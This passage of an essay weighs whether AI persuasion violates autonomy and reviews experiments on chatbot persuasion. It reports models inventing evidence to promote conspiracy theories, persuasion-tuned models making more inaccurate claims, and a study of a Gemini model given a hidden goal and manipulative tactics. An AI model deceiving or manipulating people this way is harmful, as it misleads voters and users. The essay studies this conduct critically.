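The sharpest criticism of this argument is that it rests on an untested assumption. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, denies that manipulation is the same thing as a loss of autonomy. It argues that someone can be the target of manipulation and remain fully autonomous, and that only empirical work can show whether a given technology reduces autonomy. This is a fair point. Most participants in the experiment with the biased writing assistant missed the bias, but we don't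 know whether they would have stood by their new views after learning where those views came from. Researchers could ask people that directly, but the answers would be hard to interpret for a reason specific to evaluations.

### Why evaluations may need more protection than factual beliefs

Suppose the chatbot convinces our voter that the tax will lapse after a year, and also that living in a close-knit town matters more than having money left at the end of the month. She will discover that the first belief is false when the second year's bill arrives, but if the second is also mistaken, no similar event will reveal it to her.

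It will also be harder for her to judge how the campaign changed her mind about community, because that change altered the standard she would use. When she finds out about the false claim, she can judge the campaign by the standard she had before, since she wanted the truth and didn't get it. But if she finds out how the campaign changed her mind, she will judge it partly by how much she now values community, and she may well be grateful.

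Her later approval is therefore poor evidence that the campaign respected her. It also raises a problem for premise 1. If autonomy required only that people endorse their values on reflection, a thorough enough manipulator could meet the requirement by changing the standards they use to reflect. So the test has to cover how she came to hold the evaluation as well as whether she endorses it now.

Neither difference between evaluations and factual beliefs is absolute. Ordinary people can't check a forecast of the town's traffic in twenty years, and some evaluations can be tested quickly, as when someone buys a novel on a chatbot's recommendation and soon finds they don't like it. It seems to be the deeper and more general values that need special protection. A campaign that wants a yes vote on Tuesday has little reason to change those, but a companion app that talks to someone every day for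 years might change them without anyone planning it. Klenk adds that routine reliance on persuasive systems may erode people's capacity for independent judgement, which they would need to notice such changes.

A more serious difficulty is that good influences change our standards too. A pupil who finds Bach dull may love him after three years with a good teacher, and she will then judge the lessons by standards she learned from them. Friends change what we find funny, whom we admire and how much we care about work. If altering someone's standards were enough to violate her autonomy, nobody could be autonomous, because other people shape everyone's standards in childhood. Susser and colleagues accept that we are all products of our surroundings, and that we learn even to value independence from other people.

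The music teacher is better distinguished from the chatbot by the fact that good teaching usually leaves the pupil more able to reject what the teacher thinks. The pupil may end up preferring Schubert and be able to say why. She also has other teachers, parents and friends who influence her in other directions. Openness alone can't explain the difference, since small children don't know how much their parents and teachers are shaping them. Much also depends on the relationship. Patricia Greenspan argues that manipulation, when it is wrong, breaks the terms of the relationship between the two people. A friend may tease us out of a bad mood, but our relationship with a political campaign doesn't allow it to search our old conversations for vulnerabilities.

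None of these tests draws a sharp line. A domineering friend could fail all of them, and a well-designed AI tutor might pass. That seems right, because the special status of evaluations means only that we can't rely on the person's later verdict and must look harder at how the influence worked at the time. It doesn't show that changing evaluations is wrong.

Distrusting people's own verdicts risks disrespecting them. When the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller wrote a book about manipulative selling, Sarah Skwire accused them of "contempt for the decisions made by people who are poorer" than they are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thought they were too quick to suspect manipulation whenever people chose differently than they would have. Anyone who treats a yes vote as proof that the chatbot manipulated our voter makes the same mistake, and shows her little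 more respect than the campaign did.

### Freedom of thought, mental integrity and cognitive liberty

Lawyers and philosophers have turned the same concern into claims about rights. Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of thought. Governments may limit only how people manifest their religion or beliefs, so freedom of thought itself is in effect absolute. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes a right to mental as well as physical integrity. Thomas Douglas's book *Protecting Minds* (2026) is about a right against mental interference, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the right to mental integrity as a topic related to manipulation. The newer term "cognitive liberty" usually means a person's right to control her own mind, including whether anyone may alter it.

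Much of the discussion of these rights has been about devices that read or stimulate the brain. Cheong, in *Manipulative Technologies, Privacy, and Free Speech Values*, applies these rights to generative AI and finds chatbots more worrying in one respect, because most people who use a slanted assistant don't know that there is anything to consent to. A patient who has magnetic brain stimulation can consent to it because she knows that its purpose is to alter her mental state.

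The comparison is limited because our voter can argue with a message but not with a magnetic field. An absolute freedom of thought can't protect people from every influence on their thoughts, or it would forbid teaching and campaigning. Cheong asks whether the law protects people enough from "undue interference" as they form their thoughts, but what counts as "undue" depends on which influences are legitimate, and that is still in dispute. A right to mental integrity would give courts a name for the wrong, but they would still have to decide when someone had committed it.

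Kavoliūnaitė-Ragauskienė (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Manipulation*, counts mental integrity among the things AI puts at risk, but she wouldn't restrict AI manipulation on that ground alone. Some people accept it willingly, such as those who want a health assistant to push them. She proposes asking whether the manipulation has caused harm, loss or damage to an individual or the public. Under this test, it matters whether losing autonomy is itself a harm. Susser and colleagues consider it the basic harm, from which the loss of money or other interests follows. A court that disagreed might find no reason to restrict the message that won over our contented bus passenger.

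### Do manipulated people lose their autonomy?

Sarah Buss argues that the duty not to manipulate people has relatively little to do with autonomy. Manipulators typically rely on their targets to make a choice, as our voter did when she marked the ballot herself, and in Buss's view people who still choose for themselves haven't lost their autonomy.

Renzo could agree, and add that the campaign was counting on it. Others reply that autonomy includes the ability to achieve one's chosen ends. A voter who wants to keep her bills down and falsely believes that the tax will lapse may have values of her own and reason soundly. She will still vote for something she would reject if she knew the truth.

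Buss also denies that autonomous people would refuse all manipulation. She thinks a lot of it is harmless or even welcome, and her main example is romance, which often involves a good deal of manipulation and may require it. Defenders of the autonomy argument can answer that manipulation isn't wrongful if an autonomous person would consent to it. This is a good reply, but it changes the test from what happened to people's reasoning to what they would agree to. The campaign does badly on the new test as well, because people who enjoy courtship would not usually let a stranger's software search their old chats for signs of loneliness.

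Manipulation can even leave people with more autonomy than they had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that opens up new careers and makes her better at examining her own views. In another example, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. If manipulation is wrong only because it undermines autonomy, it is hard to see what the friend did wrong, yet it would surely have been better to help her without manipulating her.

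A defender can insist that the friend did nothing wrong, or say that the friend reduced the woman's autonomy for an evening and protected it for years, so the act was partly wrong but justified overall. The second answer is more plausible, though it won't satisfy people who think we may never trade someone's autonomy now for more of it later.

### Is manipulation itself the problem?

Sophie Gibert holds the more radical view that manipulation is not wrong in itself, and that when it is wrong, it is because it infringes some other right. Parmer (2024) recounts several of her examples in *Manipulation in Work and Play*. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first so that the ties will seem cheap by comparison. A lawyer picks an expert witness who is charismatic and a family man. A basketball player mocks an opponent for playing it safe until the opponent starts taking foolish risks. Gibert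 thinks none of them has wronged anyone, even though each has made someone's reasoning worse.

Parmer replies that people do argue about whether such tactics are acceptable, so Gibert's intuitions don't settle much. Even if the tactics are permissible, the reason may be the conventions of competition, and manipulation could still be wrong where no such convention applies. Parmer also challenges Gibert's account of a case she discusses, in which Molly and Sue both like Tom, who isn't tall. Molly truthfully tells Tom that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will give up on Sue. Gibert says this is wrong because Tom has a right not to be misled. Parmer calls this explanation ad hoc and doubts that any theory of rights could forbid misleading people while permitting manipulation. If Gibert is right, everyone who has ever complained of manipulation has also misdescribed what was wrong,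 and she must explain why the mistake is so common.

For most of our campaign's messages, this disagreement makes little practical difference. Gibert could say that the campaign invaded our voter's privacy by searching her chats, and that the false claim breached her right not to be misled. It is harder for Gibert to object to the forty claims sent on the eve of the vote, which are all true and relevant and needn't involve anyone's private data. Sending them seems a shabby way to treat the voter, but unless people have a right not to be swamped, Gibert must say that it does her no wrong. Parmer's conventions wouldn't help the campaign much, because our voter isn't competing with anyone, whereas both basketball players agreed to a contest.

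Cohen argues in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* that manipulation isn't inherently wrong or even inherently bad. No feature that might make it wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. Much of it is a "social lubricant" that people use to soothe someone's insecurities or get past an awkward moment when reasoning would fail or make things worse, and Cohen thinks human life would go badly without it.

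This conclusion is fairly easy to reach if manipulation is defined broadly enough to include putting an insecure person at ease. But the word normally carries disapproval, and if we use it neutrally, we still have to explain why the bad cases are bad. Premise 3 doesn't mention manipulation, so its defender can accept Cohen's examples and ask only how the persuader worked on the person. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a host who flatters a nervous guest also works on a weakness with whatever method is effective, and few of us would say he violates the guest's autonomy. Perhaps the guest's opinion of himself for one evening is too minor to count. If it does count, premise 3 is too broad, and we need to narrow it before applying it to a chatbot designed to comfort people.

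### Always wrong, or wrong unless outweighed

Premise 5 allows for exceptions because an absolute ban on manipulation would forbid an interrogator to manipulate a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Few philosophers would accept that. A more moderate view is that manipulation is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against an act but can be outweighed. On this view, the interrogator may manipulate the terrorist, but if a straightforward question would get the same answer, he ought to ask that instead.

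On a weaker view, manipulation is wrong only *prima facie*. There is a presumption against it, but it disappears in some situations. If it disappeared in the interrogator's case, the interrogator would have no moral reason even to prefer the straightforward question. Marcia Baron has defended a combination of this view and the stronger one. Trickery in a game, for instance, may not be wrong at all, but where manipulation is wrong, a good enough reason can still outweigh the wrong. This seems the most sensible position, since it explains why people don't apologise for bluffing at poker.

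Susser and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They claim that manipulation always involves some harm but is not always wrong. They allow it when nothing else would save someone's life, and they expect such cases to be rare.

Premise 5 allows exceptions, so anyone using the argument to condemn a particular AI system must ask what the system achieves and whether a more respectful method would have worked. Our campaign is hard to defend because, even if the buses are good for the town, it could have used only the accurate figures and the cleaner's story. A health service would have a much better defence if its chatbot exaggerated the danger to get a man with chest pains to a doctor after he had ignored every accurate warning. Many people would still think the service owed him an explanation afterwards, and perhaps an apology, which suggests that they regard the exaggeration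 as wrong but outweighed by the benefit to him.

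## The case that AI persuasion is legitimate

A defender of AI persuasion can grant that the appeal to loneliness wronged our voter and still think the autonomy argument is too broad. On this view, a chatbot that argues honestly gives people reasons and leaves the decision to them. In *Sophistry on Steroids*, McKenna borrows a strict definition of rational persuasion from the philosophers Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas. Persuasion is rational only if the person changes her attitude because she recognises some of the reasons she is offered, and the persuader intends this. Chatbots may not have intentions, so McKenna applies the definition to the people who deploy them.

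### Free debate and the people who listen

Democracies settle disputes about values by letting people try to change one another's minds. Candidates, newspapers, churches and trade unions all try to change people's value judgments, and they could do little of this if they had to limit themselves to facts. The bus campaign is free to send a volunteer to our voter's door with accurate figures and the story about the hospital cleaner. A defender of AI persuasion will ask why it is worse for a chatbot to send her the same words.

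McKenna, who worries about persuasive AI on other grounds, is unconvinced by the objection that people shouldn't trust an argument that comes from a machine. Someone who hears good arguments from a chatbot for lower taxes on the rich, thinks about them and changes her mind has responded to new evidence. The source does matter when the listener can't check the figures herself. But people also lie and make mistakes, and few have a friend who is honest and well informed about everything. This reply works only if the chatbot is about as reliable as the people it replaces, which depends on the model and its instructions.

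Free debate also benefits the audience, so banning chatbot arguments could harm people even if chatbots have no rights. John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* that "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." Our voter's neighbour, who opposes the tax, may never meet anyone who can argue well for the buses. A chatbot can do so at any hour, for free, and without making him feel stupid. But Mill's argument supports a chatbot that will argue either side on request much better than one that a campaign has instructed to argue only for its own. McKenna draws a worry from the same passage, that people who rely on ready-made summaries may stop working through arguments, until nobody understands the issues. McKenna finds this a bit alarmist, because it is unclear why people would stop.

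Defenders of AI persuasion object that a rule keeping the chatbot's arguments from our voter for her own good would be paternalistic. It would treat her as someone who can't weigh those arguments, which they consider a strange way to protect her autonomy. Adults may also need less protection than critics assume. McKenna cites research suggesting that people watch for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy or doesn't have their interests at heart, which may be why marketing and propaganda usually have small effects.

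The paternalism objection doesn't apply to a ban on the false claim that the tax will lapse. Our voter wants to know what she will pay, so a ban on lying to her overrides none of her choices. The objection also doesn't apply to rules that protect other people. Everyone in the town will pay the tax if it passes, including those who never spoke to the chatbot, so they have an interest in how the campaign won its votes.

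### No neutral way to put a question

Defenders of AI persuasion can also argue, as defenders of nudges do, that some selection is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90% of patients survive it than when told that 10% die. A surgeon has to give one figure or the other, or give both and choose which comes first.

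The example of the crowded subway train showed that unavoidable influence doesn't excuse every deliberate choice. But a defender can still make the smaller claim that if every answer has some slant, nobody can fairly demand a chatbot that has none, and critics have to say which ways of choosing a slant are acceptable. A surgeon who mentions the survival rate first because the patient is too frightened to take in anything else seems to act better than one who does so to fill empty hospital beds. A chatbot could also randomize the order for each voter, so that the order wouldn't push the town as a whole in any particular direction, though it would still push each voter a little.

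### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best evidence that AI persuasion can do good comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. Many psychologists had thought that people believe such theories to meet needs, such as certainty or control, and that facts would therefore do little to change their minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested this with the language model GPT-4 Turbo. American participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then rated the model's summary of the theory from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss either the theory or an unrelated topic with the model for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. For conversations about the theory, the researchers gave the model each person's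 reasons and instructed it to argue the person out of the belief.

Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. In both, people who discussed their theory lost about a fifth of their original belief. When the researchers asked participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, their belief had not changed significantly since the end of the conversation. People who rated the theory as extremely important to their worldview moved less, by about 6 points. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker who evaluated the model's claims rated 99.2% of them true and none false.

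These exact figures now need some caution. In 2026 the journal *Science* issued an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the team had applied its screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had put extraneous rows in the public data. That September, Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted a corrected dataset with 2,044 believers in the main analyses, down from 2,190 in the original paper. They still report a reduction of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments. Independent replication is valuable here because Costello, Pennycook and Rand worked on most of the follow-up studies themselves.

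*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) changed the conversation one feature at a time to find out what made it work. Its two experiments had 2,193 participants. In the first, belief fell by 10.9 points in the standard version, by 9.1 when people knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and by 11.9 when the exchange was presented as a debate. When instructed to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, the model used stories and emotional appeals, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. The comparisons could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so a warning may still weaken the effect somewhat. In the second experiment, a single tailored message had roughly four-fifths of the effect of a whole conversation.

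The effect doesn't seem to depend on people deferring to a machine either. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the conversations still reduced these beliefs when participants took the AI for a human. This is nearly what a defender of AI persuasion would hope for, since the persuasion was open, used facts, and worked regardless of who people thought was speaking.

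The method also works on some politically charged beliefs. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) recruited 1,802 Republicans who had endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 American election, and found that the conversations reduced their confidence in those claims. The ADL, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, has published research in which short conversations reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories.

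The effect is smaller when there are few facts to offer. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, repeated the experiment within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Each time, belief fell by about 7 points more than in the control group. The public knew almost nothing about the man who shot at Trump, and the model relied less on evidence than usual. It relied more on questions and advice to be cautious.

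Later effects were mixed. Two months after the Trump conversations, participants were less likely than the comparison groups to think the truth about a second attempt on his life would stay hidden. A month after the Kirk conversations, the researchers found no effect on beliefs about a more recent attack on a church, though participants believed slightly less in conspiracies generally.

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) suggests that public bodies could use persuasive AI to help people quit smoking, and researchers have tried it on vaccine and climate scepticism. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), American adults checked claims with ChatGPT. Those who already accepted the scientific consensus tended to find what they read more credible. These correlations don't show that ChatGPT changed anyone's mind, but they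 raise the worry that the people who most need correcting will be the least willing to listen. The conspiracy experiments are more encouraging. When Costello and colleagues pooled three of them, people with relatively low trust in AI still shifted their beliefs by about 11 points.

Most of this evidence concerns factual beliefs, and nearly all the theories were probably false. We can judge a conversation about whether the moon landing happened by whether the person ends up believing the truth, but we have no such standard for a conversation about whether buses are worth the money. These experiments are good reason to think AI could correct our voter's mistaken belief about the council's passenger forecast, but they are much weaker evidence on whether it could help her decide how much her household budget should count.

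### Talking people into them

AI can also promote conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans, each of whom named a theory they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against, and the sizes of the two effects did not differ significantly. The ordinary version promoted the theories just as readily and about as effectively. Participants also rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger than those against it, perhaps because they had chosen theories they already found partly credible.

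This weakens the hope that truth will win a free debate in which AI takes part. Being able to inspect a reason helps much less if you can't tell, during the conversation, whether the model's evidence is made up.

The same experiments also give defenders of AI persuasion some support. In the first, 16% of participants changed their belief by 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. In another, arguing against a theory greatly changed what people said they would post on social media, while arguing for it had little effect. A follow-up conversation that corrected the false claims left people believing the theory less than they had at the start, although a real propagandist would not provide that correction.

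Developers can also limit a model's ability to promote such theories. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by just 4.6 points but could still lower belief about as well as before. They then allowed four newer models to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory when told to promote it, but Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by between 16 and 23 points.

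Telling the model to be accurate didn't completely remove the effect. Costello and colleagues think the model still misled people by choosing suggestive true statements and leaving out context.

### The older quarrel about advertising

People argued about whether advertising was manipulative long before chatbots. In 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called it "the manipulation of consumer desire" and compared its target to a man whom demons fill with a passion for silk shirts or orange squash. Philosophers then took up the debate, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Robert Arrington argued in 1982 that advertising very seldom manipulates its audience or undermines their autonomy. Tom Beauchamp in 1984 and Roger Crisp in 1987 argued that it can be manipulative when it works by something other than information. In 1997 Michael Phillips drew on a large body of evidence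 to argue that some advertising is manipulative but that its critics vastly overestimate its power.

These positions are largely compatible, which may be why the debate stalled. Beauchamp and Crisp can be right that an advert can manipulate people even if Arrington and Phillips are right that adverts rarely do much. Further progress would have required showing how a particular advert affected a particular person's reasoning, and adverts leave no record of that. A conversation with a chatbot leaves a transcript that shows which reasons the person heard and how she answered them, though not everything she was thinking.

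Critics of advertising also objected mainly to adverts that contain little information. Their criticism largely doesn't apply to the chatbots in the conspiracy experiments, which worked mostly by supplying information, or what looked like it. A critic of AI persuasion has to explain what can go wrong when an AI gives people reasons.

### Scale, control and respect

McKenna argues that AI persuasion can be a problem even if no single conversation is bad. People think well about an issue only if they meet a reasonably representative set of arguments about it, and McKenna calls the supply of these the "marketplace of arguments". Humans need time and effort to produce and spread arguments. Whoever runs a persuasive AI system can avoid most of that work and crowd out the other side, and quantity can make up for lower quality. McKenna compares these systems to the sophists of ancient Greece, who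 have a reputation for arguing whichever side a client paid for.

Scale matters for another reason in an election. The bus campaign's support in the town limits how many doors it can knock on, because it needs volunteers who are convinced enough to give up their evenings. A campaign with a chatbot and enough money doesn't have that limit.

McKenna also argues that only a handful of companies can build such systems. This argument looks weaker now that Hackenburg and colleagues have made a model that runs on a laptop as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. A defender of AI persuasion can now say that the opponents of the bus tax should get their own chatbot. This is a reasonable answer to campaign chatbots, but not to the assistant that half the town already consults. Its owner can decide which arguments those people see, and a rival with its own chatbot can't do much to change that.

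Good intentions won't settle whether AI persuasion is legitimate. McKenna imagines health officials using persuasive AI to win support for a new vaccine. People who distrust the vaccine will be suspicious of the chatbot too, and will dispute any claim that it presents the evidence fairly.

Even an honest argument can be disrespectful. In the 2014 article *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, the philosopher George Tsai argued that giving someone reasons can express distrust in her ability to find or weigh them herself, and can intrude on her while she is making up her own mind. The people who make the paternalism objection are therefore open to it themselves. If our voter has said that she wants a week to think about the tax on her own, even giving her the accurate figures is an intrusion. Tsai's argument has little force against the conspiracy conversations, because participants had signed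 up for a study. It applies much more strongly to a system that starts conversations with thousands of people who never asked for one.

Neither side has to defend lies or secret appeals to someone's loneliness. Much of their remaining disagreement depends on factual questions, such as whether people respond to the quality of an AI system's reasons or only to the number of them, whether they would notice what it left out, and whether they hear the other side before they act. It also matters whether the shifts that researchers measure in paid experiments occur in ordinary life, where, as Simon points out, getting people's attention is the harder task. If people mostly respond to the number of reasons and hear from only one system, then free debate and the interests of listeners, which defenders cite in support of AI persuasion, become reasons to restrict it.

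## Do AI systems change minds by giving reasons?

Chatbots that change people's political opinions seem to do so mainly by giving them information. This is the most consistent finding of the large experiments on AI persuasion, and it makes the practice harder to call manipulation, because supplying information is close to the ideal of rational persuasion. But some of the information is wrong, nearly all of it favours one side, and chatbots supply it faster than anyone could check it.

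### What made the chatbots persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest experiments, working with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In all, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured shifts in opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, relative to people who had no persuasive conversation.

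The size of the model mattered less than many people had feared. Models trained with ten times as much computing power shifted opinions by about 1.6 points more. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points although they were probably the same size, so the gap presumably came from post-training. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51%, and prompting raised it by as much as 27%. Using information about the participant added less than a point.

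The prompt to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some prompts based on well-known theories of persuasion did worse than the plain instruction, including one that told the model to recast the issue in moral terms.

Hackenburg and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. With the facts prompt, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten with other prompts. Each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. They estimate that information density explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all their conditions, and 75% among models post-trained by commercial developers. These are correlations, and a prompt that produces more claims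 probably also changes the length and tone of the replies.

### The cost in accuracy

The researchers used a language model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims on a scale from 0 to 100, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. 81% of the claims scored above 50, a lenient threshold for accuracy. But the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

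| Change | Effect on persuasion | Claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Facts prompt, GPT-4o (March 2025) | Up 2.3 points (average for all models) | 78% to 62% |
| Facts prompt, GPT-4.5 (second study) | As above | 70% to 56% |
| Facts prompt, GPT-4.5 (third study) | As above | 82% to 72% |
| Newer GPT-4o instead of older | Up 3.5 points | Down 12.5 points |
| Reward model added to open models | Up 2.3 points | Down 2.2 points |
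| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | No reliable change | Up 4.9 points |

Someone who thinks AI persuasion is mostly harmless could reasonably dismiss the small loss from the reward model. The loss from the facts prompt is much harder to dismiss, because with that prompt more than a third of the newer GPT-4o's claims failed a lenient test.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training. Opinions would shift by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. This system would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them would be inaccurate. The average condition produced 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. A person talking to the combined system would therefore encounter six or seven inaccurate claims and about fifteen accurate ones, compared with about one and five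 in the average condition. Whether she ends up better informed depends on which claims she remembers and believes.

David Rand, a senior author of the study, thinks the false claims are not what makes the chatbots persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," he says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. In his view, a chatbot that has to keep producing facts runs out of good ones and starts using bad ones.

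Some evidence suggests that AI does not get its persuasive power from lying. When researchers told one large model to use made-up information, it persuaded people no better than it did without that instruction. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. More usefully, for a given total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. False claims could still work just as well as true ones, however.

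### Voters in three countries

In experiments that *Nature* published in December 2025, Hause Lin, Rand and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could change people's views of candidates. Participants rated the candidates, exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported one of them, and rated them again. The chatbot had instructions to be respectful and stick to facts (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). Participants knew it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

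In a US study of 2,306 people before the 2024 presidential election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. One supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him, according to Gabriela Czarnek, a co-author, in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), Cornell University's account of the study, gives the second figure as 1.51 points. The effect was modest on either figure, but the shift towards Harris was about four times what researchers had measured for political adverts in 2016 and 2020.

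The effects were much larger in other votes. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved people who opposed a candidate by about 10 points. A smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs also produced a double-digit shift. The difference is probably because most Americans had already made up their minds about Trump, whereas few people in Massachusetts had spent years arguing about psychedelics.

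About a third of the effect remained after a month. The political scientist Lisa Argyle, who wrote a commentary on the research, told Science News that the chatbots changed how warmly people felt about the opposing candidate but not what they thought of their own. Few of the American participants changed their views enough to change their vote.

These experiments provide better evidence that facts matter. When the researchers prevented the chatbot from using facts and data, its effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. Vargiu and Nai add that, of the 27 rhetorical strategies the researchers analysed, supplying factual information was among the strongest predictors of success. Emotional appeals and explicit calls to vote were rarer and less persuasive.

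Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting their opponents. The researchers checked this finding with politically balanced groups of ordinary people. Czarnek attributes the difference to an imbalance in what people share online, which the models reproduce. Whatever the cause, two voters could get information of different quality from similar chatbots with the same instructions to be truthful, depending on which candidate the chatbot supported. According to Waldron, Rand adds that even accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

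### AI against human experts

If information persuades people, those who are good at assembling it should persuade well too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether their partner was human. On British policy issues, AI shifted opinions 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public and 5.6 points more than the best performers in a persuasion tournament.

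AI also beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and had done about eight hours of paid research, and the best of them could win £1,000. But they couldn't write as fast as AI. They averaged 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half over each, while AI averaged 294 words and replied almost at once.

The researchers invited the debaters back, and 43 returned for coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see how it would have responded at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, they made 54% more checkable claims, but AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

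The AI system's lead over coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers made it write at human speed and length. This slower version made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better or worse than the debaters. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned from it both fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell only about half as much. The limits therefore seem to have made it less informative, more than less pleasant to talk to.

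The number of claims also predicted how persuasive the humans were. Jillian Fisher, a researcher on AI and society, had told Science News that it was an open question why listing facts makes chatbots, but not people, more persuasive. The new evidence suggests that listing facts works for people too, but they can't produce them nearly as fast.

The accuracy of the claims seems to have mattered surprisingly little. Across 13 groups of conversations, the total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. With so few groups, I don't put much weight on that gap alone. But accurate and inaccurate claims also predicted persuasion about equally well, and both predicted how much people felt they had learned. People whose partner made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think the partner had lied or made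 things up.

In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to AI or to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

This is weaker evidence for persuasion by reasons than it first appears. The AI had instructions to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, and participants rated it higher than the canvassers for doing so. But they rated it higher on all seven mechanisms that the researchers asked about, with the largest gaps for getting people to plan how they would give and for building their commitment. These ratings may only reflect a general sense of having been convinced. Still, Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations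 packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action, so what changes people's opinions may not be what gets them to donate.

### Whether manipulative tactics predict success

None of these experiments tested whether a chatbot that tried to manipulate people would have done better. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, the Google DeepMind study from March 2026, made that comparison directly, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. A third of them talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro that had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a version that had the same kind of goal but no such instructions, and was warned not to deceive anyone or invent information. The rest read cards that favoured one side.

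There were three tasks, and each ended with a chance to act:

- **Public policy:** the model argued for or against a policy. Participants could then sign a petition and give up part of a bonus to a campaign group.
- **Finance:** participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then stake a real bonus on their choice or ask to see a financial adviser.
- **Health:** participants chose between two food supplements, one more effective and the other with less risk of side effects. They could then give up some of their bonus for a trial or ask to see a health adviser.

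The petitions, supplements and funds were all invented, and the researchers told participants so afterwards.

In the policy task, the model instructed to manipulate used at least one of the eight listed tactics in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the other version. Both did better than the cards at strengthening opinions, reversing them and getting people to sign the petition, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two versions.

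Results on the other tasks were more mixed. AI was most effective in finance, where the manipulative version was better at strengthening existing preferences, but not at reversing them or getting people to stake money. It was least effective in health, where the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening preferences. The manipulative version, however, reversed more health preferences than either the cards or the other version. So manipulation sometimes helped, but a model that used more of it did not reliably get better results.

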